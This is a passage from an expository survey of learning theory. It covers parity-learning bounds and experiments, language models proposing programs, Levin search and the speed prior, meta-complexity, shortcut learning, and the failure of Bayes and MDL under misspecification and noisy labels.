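This gives a lower bound in Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model, where a learner sees only averages of limited accuracy, never individual examples. Suppose each average is as accurate as one taken over t examples, so that it can reveal a correlation only if the correlation is larger than about 1/√t. Since the squares of the rules' correlations with a given g sum to at most 1, at most t rules can have a correlation that large. Each average therefore tests for at most t of the N possible rules,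 and the learner needs about N/t averages. Either t or the number of averages must then be at least √N, which is about 4.2 million for the ten-position rules.

Singhal and colleagues apply this bound to a simplified form of gradient descent. Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, updates a single weight, and rounds every example's contribution to the gradient to b bits. For the method to reach an error of at most 25% on every parity rule of a given size, with probability at least 5/6, the total number of examples must be at least proportional to

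√N / 2^b.

Ignoring the constant of proportionality, which the theorem doesn't specify, this is about 2 million examples for one-bit gradients and 16,000 for eight-bit gradients. An exhaustive search needs 51 examples.

The bound weakens quickly as precision rises. With 16-bit gradients it gives about 64 examples, and above 22 bits it falls below one, so for this problem it doesn't restrict training in the common 32-bit format. A very precise gradient could encode an entire example, since a 100-bit input and its label take only 101 bits. The theorem also requires fresh examples at every step, while people usually train networks by going through the same data many times. Whether ordinary training fails on parities therefore has to be tested by experiment.

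### Training networks on parities

Singhal and colleagues trained BLOOM-75M, a small transformer, on 100,000 examples of a ten-position parity rule with 100-bit inputs. After a thousand passes through the data, it correctly labelled 99.8% of the training examples but only 50.7% of new ones, so it had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Random weights are biased towards simple functions, as the previous section describes, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach a particular short rule.

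With 20-bit inputs, of which ten mattered, the same network still scored only 53.9%. But in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), a small network of three fully connected layers reliably learned parities in which half of the input positions matter, using 8,000 examples for 16-bit inputs and 80,000 for 22-bit inputs. Those 80,000 examples cover less than 2% of the 4.2 million possible 22-bit inputs, so the network must have found the rule. It still used far more examples than an exhaustive search, which would need only 27 to pick out the rule from about 705,000 candidates.

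The transformer behaved differently when Paren gave it more data. When trained for a fixed 10,000 steps, it did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. The table shows its accuracy on 18-bit parities, first with the fixed number of steps and then with steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Fixed steps, training accuracy | Fixed steps, test accuracy | Proportional steps, training accuracy | Proportional steps, test accuracy |
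|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and fixed steps, the transformer memorised the data. With 80,000 it couldn't even fit the training set in the steps available. Ten times as many steps let it learn the rule perfectly, so the extra examples slowed training down without lowering the accuracy it could eventually reach. (Both settings use 10,000 steps at 8,000 examples, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% reflects variation between runs.)

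Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a similar effect in a two-layer network learning a parity of six positions out of 20. When they trained on the same 16,384 examples at every step, the network learned the rule in 1,500 steps. Training on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000 steps, and each step required 64 times as much computation, so using the smaller set reduced total computation by a factor of about 100.

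Liu and colleagues trace the speed-up from small data sets to chance patterns in the samples. In a two-layer network, the gradient for the first layer is multiplied by the weights of the second, so the first layer learns faster once the second has grown. In a random sample of n examples, the labels have chance correlations of about 1/√n with other functions of the input, which is 0.8% for 16,384 examples. These correlations make the second layer grow, and they disappear when the data include every input. Two results support this explanation. A small data set with random labels sped up learning about as much as one with real labels, and the advantage of small data sets shrank substantially when the researchers adjusted the initial weights or the learning rate of each layer separately.

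This is consistent with the Occam bound. For an MDL learner, whose search is complete, additional examples help only by ruling out wrong rules. A network that has to reach the rule within a limited number of steps also depends on how the examples affect training speed.

When Paren made some of the training labels wrong, the transformer still often learned the parity, while the simpler network tended to memorise the wrong labels. With clean labels, the simpler network did better on long parities, especially when it had a lot of data. The architectures may not be the only cause of these differences, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and Paren trained only the transformer with dropout and weight decay, two techniques that discourage memorising.

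Errors in the inputs can also keep a network from learning a short rule. Peters and colleagues flipped random input bits in the training data, left the labels correct, and tested networks on clean inputs. When the rule was a parity of four of the 20 input bits, transformers learned it more often than LSTMs, though both failed in many runs. When the rule was a random function of a few bits, transformers usually failed to learn it, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

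A short rule can be hard to learn from noisy inputs because the rule that best fits them may be even simpler. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 25%. When a learner sees three 1s, the chance that the original bits were all 1 is 0.75^3, or 42%. Answering 0 every time therefore gives the fewest errors on the noisy data, but it is wrong on one in eight clean inputs. More noisy data makes a learner that minimises its training errors more likely to choose the wrong rule. A learner that modelled the noise could still recover the true rule.

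### Letting a language model propose the programs

Singhal and colleagues looked for a way to learn from as few examples as a program search needs, without trying every program. For each task, they used 200 labelled examples and showed 100 of them to a language model, which proposed up to five Python programs. They ran each program on the other 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. The language model received no feedback from these results.

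They tested the method on 13 tasks. In the table below, the cellular automaton task is to update each bit of a string according to its neighbours and then compute the parity of the result. The primality task is to decide whether a 100-digit number is prime, and the SHA-256 task is to compute the parity of the output of a standard cryptographic hash function. The inputs have 100 bits or digits, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

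| Method | Examples | Ten-position parity | Cellular automaton | Primality | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 200 | 49.3% | 50.4% | 61.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained from scratch | 200 | 50.3% | 49.4% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| BLOOM-75M, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% | 59.9% | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking labels inputs directly, with tools | 200 | 79.0% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
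| GPT-5 Thinking proposes programs, no tools | 200 | 50.4% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking proposes programs, with tools | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro proposes programs, with tools | 200 | 100% | 52.9% | 100% | 50.3% |

The tools let the model write and run code before submitting a program, so each proposal can involve its own long search. According to a record of its work on the parity task, GPT-5 set up and solved the linear equations described earlier. On the cellular automaton task the linear equations failed, so it tried non-linear features, such as the number of changes from 0 to 1, until a combination fitted. The whole procedure took about 2.1 seconds per training example, or seven minutes for 200 examples.

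The method still needs enough examples to identify the rule. When Singhal and colleagues supplied only ten examples of the parity rule, the chosen program fitted them all but scored 49.3% on new inputs. Ten yes/no labels are too few to single out one rule among 1.7 × 10^13.

### Proposal mass instead of shortness

The guarantee for this method doesn't depend on the length of the program. It depends on the *proposal mass* p, the probability that a single proposal has an error of at most ε. The chance that k independent proposals all miss is (1 − p)^k, so at least one of them is good with high probability if k is large enough. Singhal and colleagues prove that if

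k ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program has an error of at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of held-out examples. With five proposals and δ = 0.01, p must be about 65%. A program typed at random with the right number of characters would compute the parity rule with a probability of around 10^(−200).

With 100 held-out examples, the square-root term is 39 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. The noise-free argument gives a tighter bound. If one of five programs predicts every held-out label correctly, its error is at most ln(5/0.01)/100, or 6.2%, with 99% confidence. With 200 examples, the Occam bound for a 100-character program exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

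The Occam bound requires a prior that is fixed in advance, but the language model proposes programs after seeing data. The second set of examples solves this problem because the five programs are fixed before they are tested on that set. The union bound then only has to cover those five, however many programs the model tried on the first set.

The prior in this method is therefore learned, and it favours programs that resemble those in the model's training data. Primality tests and parity checks are standard exercises, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. When they added 47 to each number before testing whether it was prime, the correct program grew by only a few characters, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% for GPT-5 and 68.1% for Gemini. This suggests that shortness alone does not determine which programs the models propose.

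The SHA-256 result fits the same explanation. A program for the task is short because Python's standard library includes the hash function, and 100 held-out examples would confirm it almost beyond doubt. But the examples look random to anyone who hasn't thought of trying SHA-256, and a search can't use them to approach the right program step by step. Accuracy was about 50%, so neither model submitted that program.

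The count of 200 examples also leaves out the enormous amount of text and code used to train the language model. That training is shared across every task the model works on, but it partly explains why so few examples are needed. Program search's advantage over other methods shrinks when the task has no neat textbook rule. On five ordinary data tables, covering subjects such as income and diabetes, it did about as well as standard methods and was the most accurate on only one.

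### Charging for running time

A complexity prior gives the same weight to a fast program and a slow one of the same length. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin proposed a search that accounts for both length and speed. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits about 2^(−L) of the total computing time, so a program that needs t steps to reproduce the data finishes after about 2^L × t steps of the whole search. The search works without identifying which programs will run forever, because those programs use up only their own shares of the time.

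Suppose a 40-bit program takes 1,000 steps to run, and a 30-bit program that also fits the data takes a billion. Searching programs in order of length would return the 30-bit program. Levin's search would find the 40-bit program after about 10^15 steps, a thousand times sooner than it would find the 30-bit one. The corresponding measure of complexity, Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length, as Goldberg and colleagues explain in their survey, so the 40-bit program scores about 50 and the 30-bit program about 60.

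Using Kt instead of length as a prior requires few extra examples when the true rule is fast. A rule that takes a million steps gets 20 extra bits, which adds about 280 examples to the sufficient sample at 5% error. But Levin's search method is still practical only for very short programs, because its factor of 2^L is above 10^200 for a 100-character program.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) applies a similar idea to predicting sequences. Roughly, it divides a program's weight by the time the program takes to produce the sequence so far. Slow programs soon get almost no weight, so a predictor can ignore them and still compute the prior's probabilities to any desired accuracy, which no program can do for Solomonoff's mixture.

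In exchange, a predictor that uses the speed prior has no fixed limit on its total number of mistakes. If a program of L bits produces the first n symbols of a sequence in t(n) steps, its weight is about 2^(−L)/t(n). By the halving argument used for Solomonoff's mixture, the predictor then makes at most about L + log₂ t(n) mistakes. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, the limit is about 1,040 mistakes after a million symbols and 1,060 after a billion, compared with a constant 1,000 for Solomonoff's predictor. The speed prior suits a world whose regularities are quick to compute, because if the running time doubles with each new symbol, the limit grows by one mistake per symbol and guarantees nothing.

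### How hard it is to find short programs in general

A fast algorithm can learn parities without noise, and a language model can find programs for many familiar rules. Whether a fast method could work for every short rule is a question for *meta-complexity*, the study of how hard it is to compute the complexity of a given object. In its best-known problem, MINKT, we are given a string, a size limit and a time limit, and must decide whether some program within the size limit prints the string within the time limit. We can check a given program quickly by running it, but finding one, or deciding that none exists, appears to be much harder.

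The strongest evidence for this comes from cryptography. A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random seed, perhaps 256 bits, into a much longer string, perhaps a million bits, that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a million coin tosses. Its output has a short description, the generator plus the seed, while a string of real coin tosses almost certainly has none. A fast algorithm for MINKT could distinguish the two, which would break the generator. So if secure generators exist, MINKT has no fast algorithm.

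The same argument applies to learning from labelled examples. Suppose a cryptographic function with a secret 128-bit key labels the inputs. If the learner knows the function but not the key, about 1,870 examples are enough for 5% error by the Occam bound. But if the function is secure, no fast algorithm without the key can tell its labels from coin tosses, so no fast learner can predict them noticeably better than chance. Goldberg and colleagues show that secure cryptography rules out fast general learners, even ones that only have to do slightly better than guessing on average over randomly chosen rules.

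These results are about learners that must handle every rule a small circuit can compute. Goldberg and colleagues note that the success of practical machine learning doesn't conflict with them, because practical methods aren't guaranteed to learn every such rule. A narrower class may still have a fast method, as parities do. The result for secret keys doesn't apply directly to the SHA-256 task, since that function has no key and a learner could guess that the function is SHA-256.

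We know less without assumptions from cryptography. If a problem is *NP-complete*, a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. As of October 2026, nobody had proved that MINKT is NP-complete. Nobody knew, either, whether a fast way to estimate how compressible strings are, given a time limit, would make all such problems easy on typical inputs.

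Goldberg and colleagues also present a 2026 theorem in the other direction. If a fast algorithm could estimate time-limited description lengths to within a small margin, there would be a fast version of Solomonoff's predictor for every sequence that a short, fast program generates. The method uses most of the past as background information and conditions its prediction only on a short recent stretch of it, because conditioning on the entire past can take time exponential in the length of the generating program.

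The known proof for the time-limited predictor requires much more data than the proof for Solomonoff's predictor, which has no time limit. Suppose an s-bit program generates the sequence, and we want predictions within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions. The proof for Solomonoff's predictor requires a sequence length proportional to s/(ε²δ). For the time-limited predictor, predicting one bit at a time, the required length is proportional to s/(ε⁶δ⁵), apart from logarithmic factors. With ε and δ both at 0.1, and ignoring constants, the second length is 100 million times the first. Both are upper bounds, so a better proof might reduce the difference.

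## When does a preference for simple models mislead?

A preference for short rules can mislead a learner when an assumption behind the earlier guarantees fails. New inputs may come from a different distribution than the training data, and a short rule that worked in training may then fail. The true model may not be among the learner's hypotheses, in which case a Bayesian or MDL learner can keep choosing a bad hypothesis no matter how much data it gets. Labels may also be noisy, and a learner that fits every label carries the noise into its predictions on new inputs.

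### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A *shortcut* is a simple rule that fits the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, if most water birds in a set of photographs appear in front of water, a learner can sort the birds by background, but it will then misclassify a duck standing on grass.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a neural network will rely on a shortcut by treating the network as an MDL learner. Suppose a rule p takes L(p) bits to describe, and encoding a label with its predictions takes D(p) more bits on average than encoding it with the true probabilities. For N examples, the learner picks the rule with the smallest value of

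L(p) + N × D(p).

As in the earlier calculation for pairs of hypotheses, a cheap, inaccurate rule wins at first and a more accurate one overtakes it later.

To test this, Marty and colleagues made a task from pictures of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is 5 or more, and noise flips some labels. Each picture belongs to one of two environments. In one, red digits have label 1 and green digits have label 0, and in the other the colours are reversed. The last column of pixels holds a watermark, a random pattern from the environment's own bank of up to 100.

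A learner can use these cues in three ways. It can learn "red means 1", which is right 75% of the time if 75% of the pictures come from the first environment. It can learn the shape of the digit, which is harder but works in both environments. Or it can memorise the watermarks to tell which environment a picture comes from, and the colour then gives the label exactly, including the flipped ones.

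Suppose 15% of the labels are flipped, and the colour, shape and watermark rules take 100, 1,000 and 5,000 bits to describe. (These lengths are made up for illustration.) The colour rule leaves 0.81 bits to encode per label, the shape rule 0.61 and the watermark rule none. If we ignore rules that combine shape and colour, the total costs in bits are:

| Examples | Colour | Shape | Watermark and colour |
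|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 911 | 1,610 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,156 | 4,049 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,213 | 7,098 | 5,000 |

The learner uses the shape, the rule that works everywhere, only between about 4,500 and 6,600 examples. With fewer, it relies on colour and fails if the second environment becomes the more common one. With more, it relies on the watermarks and fails on pictures from a new environment with watermarks it has never seen. Its accuracy on the training distribution keeps improving throughout. If the watermark rule took only 3,000 bits, the learner would never use the shape and would switch directly from colour to watermarks at about 3,600 examples.

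Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately, using small networks with two hidden layers. Across many settings of noise, environment shares and watermark banks, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks stopped relying on the colour cue earlier when it was less reliable, and they took longer to adopt the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. They changed cues gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden switch.

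The agreement is less surprising given how they measured L(p). They trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative and added up the excess loss before the networks had learned the cue. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment supports the trade-off in the formula, but it doesn't show that an independent measure of simplicity, such as program length, would predict the switches.

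Besides collecting more data, another way to get past a shortcut is to balance the two environments, which makes colour useless on its own and moves the first switch earlier. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data helps, because a network that already recognises shapes needs fewer additional bits for the shape rule.

### Rules that fail on longer inputs

Enough data will refute the colour rule because it makes mistakes in training, but no amount of data from the same distribution can refute a shortcut that fits every training example. Yang and colleagues studied such shortcuts in small transformers that evaluate nested expressions, with all arithmetic modulo 10. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which counts as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some functions call themselves, so a short expression may need a long computation.

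Two models of the same design were trained on the same computations. The full-trace model reads everything written so far, as in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, reads only that context and returns only the answer.

According to the i.i.d. theorem described earlier, reading the full trace raises the sufficient number of examples by at most a constant factor. The experimental results were consistent with the theorem. The recursive model reached high accuracy with fewer examples, but the full-trace model caught up and both became nearly perfect.

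Yang and colleagues then trained both models only on computations of up to 595 tokens (words, digits and symbols) and tested them on longer ones.

| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Full-trace model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
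| more than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On long computations, the full-trace model is about as accurate as guessing a digit at random. When Yang and colleagues trained both models on computations with at most ten levels of nested calls and tested them on deeper ones, the full-trace model's accuracy also fell steadily, while the recursive model's stayed high.

A shortcut may not be the only reason for the collapse on long traces. Both models learn a separate vector for each position in their input, and the full-trace model never saw positions beyond 595 in training. The recursive model reads much shorter contexts, at most 115 tokens in training, and its drop on the longest computations comes partly from contexts longer than that. When Yang and colleagues left out computations with these longer contexts, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0%.

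A second set of experiments is better evidence for shortcuts, because Yang and colleagues deliberately built them into the training data. In one case, the expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long subproblem with value z. In training, they set Y to z − z⁴, so the answer was always z. The full-trace model can copy z from the record of the subproblem, but the recursive model has only z⁴ when it does the final addition. Modulo 10, z⁴ doesn't determine z, because the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 are all 1.

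When Y was chosen at random at test time, the full-trace model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the old value z in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model still scored 87.3%. Across all six planted shortcuts, the full-trace model scored at least 99.7% on the training distribution. After the change, it scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

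Yang and colleagues also prove that an MDL learner that prefers such a shortcut must fail on a subproblem from its training data. Suppose the learner finds a rule for full traces that is shorter than every rule that fits the training data by reading only the current subproblem. Then, in at least one training case, the rule answers correctly when it reads the full trace but gives a different answer when it reads the subproblem alone. Otherwise, the rule would also fit the data when it read only the subproblems, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

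A preference for short rules can select a rule that fails on longer inputs or one that extends to them correctly, depending on how long the observed inputs are. Suppose the true rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the learner sees every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists them may be shorter than one that counts, but the list wrongly rejects 000111. If the learner sees every string of up to 20 symbols, about two million in all, the list needs ten entries and the counting rule is probably shorter.

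*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if some learner can be sure of finding the right rule for all lengths after seeing every input up to a certain length, then a learner that picks the simplest fitting rule can too. This is because only finitely many wrong rules are at least as short as the true one, and each of them gives a wrong answer on some input of finite length. But the guarantee requires seeing every input up to the necessary length, not just a random sample.

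### Distrusting solutions that look too simple

In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) propose the opposite preference when a problem is hard. They argue that a task that took evolution millions of years and has occupied engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very simple rule that appears to solve it is probably a shortcut.

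Dagaev and colleagues use a deliberately weak model to find such rules. In one test, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the class. A one-layer model identified 97.04% of new coloured digits, and a 56-layer network identified 99.90%. On uncoloured digits, the one-layer model's accuracy fell to 61.73% and the large network's to 38.41%. They treat the small gap between the two models on coloured digits as a warning sign of a shortcut. The sign isn't conclusive, because the one-layer model also reaches 90.80% when trained and tested on ordinary digits, which have no planted shortcut.

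They also used a weak model to weight the training images for a strong one. Each image's weight was 1 minus the probability that the weak model assigned to the correct label, so images that the weak model classified correctly with high confidence counted for little. They tried this on all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. In 30% of the training images they planted a shortcut, either a three-pixel line that was red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern.

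With ordinary training, the strong network did badly on test images that carried the other class's mark. With each training image weighted by the weak model, the strong network's accuracy was similarly high on images with swapped marks, correct marks and no marks. Weights from a second strong network worked much less well, because that network also learned the unmarked images. A simple classifier could tell marked images from unmarked ones with 91.5% accuracy using the weak model's weights, but with only 70.0% using the second strong network's, the same as it would get by calling every image unmarked.

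There is no reliable way to choose how weak the weak model should be. If it is strong enough to learn the real features, the method discards useful images. Dagaev and colleagues found the smallest benefits on the easiest pairs of classes, probably for this reason.

We can express their proposal as a prior that moves weight away from the shortest rules. If we divide the weight of every rule below some length by 1,000, each becomes in effect ten bits longer. This stops an MDL learner from choosing a shortcut slightly shorter than the truth, such as one eight bits shorter, but not one that is 50 bits shorter. If the true rule is itself very short, the learner needs only about 140 more examples at 5% error.

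### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian or MDL learner can also fail when test and training data come from the same distribution. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a problem in which such a learner stays worse than its best hypothesis however many examples it sees. (*Misspecification* means that none of the learner's hypotheses is the true distribution.)

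In their construction, every input is an endless list of bits, and classifier number j simply answers with bit j. We can generate an example of the problem as follows:

- Toss a fair coin to choose the label.
- Make bit 0 equal to the label with probability 80%.
- Make the example "easy" with probability 40% and "hard" with probability 60%.
- If it is easy, set all the other bits equal to the label. If it is hard, choose each of them by a separate coin toss.

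Classifier 0 is wrong 20% of the time. Every other classifier is wrong on half of the hard examples, or 30% of the time.

After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has a 2^(−600) probability of having fitted them all. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one of the first 2^600 or so will probably fit every example. If the prior gives classifier number k a weight of roughly 1/k, describing that classifier takes a little over 600 bits. Classifier 0 takes few bits to describe, but specifying which 200 labels it gets wrong takes about 720 bits. The MDL learner therefore picks the bad classifier, which has an error of 30% on new examples.

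More data don't help. With 10,000 examples, the description lengths are about 6,000 bits for the lucky classifier and 7,200 bits for the good one. The earlier lucky classifier has made mistakes by then, but a higher-numbered one has replaced it. This continues as long as the bad classifiers' error rate is below half the entropy of the good classifier's error rate. That limit is 36.1% in this example, so the bad classifiers' error rate can exceed the good one's by up to 16 percentage points.

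Averaging over all the classifiers doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all the posterior weight moves to lucky classifiers that are slightly worse than chance on hard examples. Grünwald and Langford do show that a Bayesian learner's error is limited. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, and its total loss is at most slightly more than the good classifier's. If the good classifier has an error of 5%, its loss is 0.286 bits per example, so over a long run the Bayesian learner is wrong at most about 28.6% of the time. The construction forces an error of about 14.3%.

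The earlier convergence theorems don't apply because they require the true distribution to be among the hypotheses. To use Bayes' theorem with yes/no rules, people usually assume that noise flips the rule's answer with the same probability for every input. That assumption is false here because the label is certain when all of an input's bits agree. If some classifier with constant noise were the truth, the posterior would concentrate on it with probability 1. Otherwise, the learner can fail even if classifier 0 starts with 99% of the prior.

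The construction also needs a class of rules with infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls slowly. If the weight of classifier k is about 1/k², describing the lucky classifier takes 1,200 bits instead of 600, and the MDL learner correctly chooses classifier 0. The construction can still cause a smaller failure when the good classifier's error is low, such as raising the error from 5% to 7.2%.

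### Weakening the likelihood

Grünwald and Langford point out that using the same prior differently avoids the problem. In the earlier bound for noisy labels, the penalty for a rule is the square root of its description length divided by twice the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier has no training errors, but its bound is about 46%. If classifier 0 has half the prior, its bound is about 26%, so a learner that minimises the bound chooses classifier 0.

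A Bayesian learner can achieve something similar by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, called the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior. Each example then counts as less evidence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) tests this on linear regression, using a model that assumes equal noise for every input and data whose noise varies. With ordinary Bayesian inference, the posterior moved to models of increasing dimension as data accumulated. The paper's *SafeBayes* method, which sets the learning rate from the data, tended to choose small rates in such cases and gave encouraging results.

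For an MDL learner, a learning rate of 1/λ is the same as multiplying the description length of the rule by λ. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, calculate how bad the result can be for every λ as the number of examples grows without limit. If the best short rule has error L* and H is the entropy function in bits, the worst-case error for λ up to 1 is

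1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

For larger λ, they give a longer formula. The table shows the worst-case error for two values of L*.

| Weight λ on description length | Best rule has 10% error | Best rule has 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 63% |
| 1 (ordinary MDL) | 28% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 27% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 11% | 21% |

The 39% for ordinary MDL is the worst case over all problems, and it is higher than the 36% in Grünwald and Langford's construction. These limits assume the least favourable prior and data, so a learner with a sensible prior may do much better.

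No fixed λ removes the gap, so λ has to grow with the number of examples, m. Zhu and Srebro's guarantee is best when λ is about √(m/(K + log₂ m)), where K is the description length of the best rule in bits. For a 40-bit rule, this is about 14 at 10,000 examples and 129 at a million. λ can be set without knowing K, because any λ proportional to √m eventually brings the error down to L*. But if λ grows faster than m, the learner may ignore the data and do no better than guessing.

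Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, extend these results to learners that choose a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule, and find the same worst-case errors. They also show that changing λ is equivalent to changing the learner's prior for the noise level. If that prior stays fixed as the sample grows, the learner fails in the same way as with λ = 1. Full Bayesian averaging also fails this way, but they leave open whether a growing λ fixes it.

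### Fitting every noisy label

The learners above may accept some training errors in exchange for a shorter rule. Setting λ to 0 gives a learner that must fit every label if it can and uses description length only to choose among the rules that do. With noisy labels and an unfavourable prior, its error can approach 100%. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, show that it does better when description length means the length of a program. If noise flips each label independently with probability L*, the error of the shortest fitting program approaches

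2L*(1 − L*).

With 10% noise this error is 18%, compared with 10% for a learner that knew the true rule. With 20% noise it is 32%, compared with 20%.

One program that fits all the training labels consists of the true rule and a list of the inputs whose labels were flipped. It would predict almost as well as the true rule, since new inputs are rarely on the list. But with 1,000 examples, 100-bit inputs and 10% of labels flipped, the list takes about 10,000 bits, and a much shorter program fits the same labels.

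The shorter program uses a function that turns a seed and an input into a pseudo-random bit, which is 1 for about 10% of inputs. If the bit is 1, the program reverses the true rule's answer. A given seed produces the right pattern of reversals on all 1,000 training inputs with probability about 2^(−469). We can therefore expect one working seed among slightly more than 2^469, and writing it down takes about 470 bits.

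This program also reverses the true rule's answer on about 10% of new inputs. Noise flips 10% of the new labels too, so the program is wrong when exactly one of the two reversals happens, with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Preferring the shortest program makes predictions worse here, because the longer list of exceptions would have caused fewer errors.

Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest program must behave like this, even if it works differently. Any program that fits the labels must contain about 469 bits of information about the noise. The shortest one contains little else besides the true rule, so it can't also record which inputs were in the training set. It must therefore treat new inputs much like the training inputs and differ from the true rule on about 10% of them.

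The result depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose 20% of inputs have coin-toss labels and the rest have no noise. The best possible error is again 10%, but the shortest fitting program also approaches 10%, because any guess about a coin toss is wrong half the time. For arbitrary noise, Manoj and Srebro prove an upper limit of 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), or 28% when the best rule has an error of 10%. They don't know whether the shortest fitting program does worse than 18% on any problem where the best rule has that error.

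Researchers call this *tempered* overfitting, because the error stays above the best possible level but below that of guessing. Real networks also often fit noisy labels, but Manoj and Srebro's proof doesn't cover them, since their short program takes an astronomical time to run. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves similar limits for the smallest network that fits all the labels and for a random network that fits them. The proof combines a network that computes the true rule with one that memorises the flipped labels. Its guarantees hold only when there are many more than d² log d examples for d-bit inputs (about 46,000 for 100-bit inputs, ignoring constants), but few enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice.
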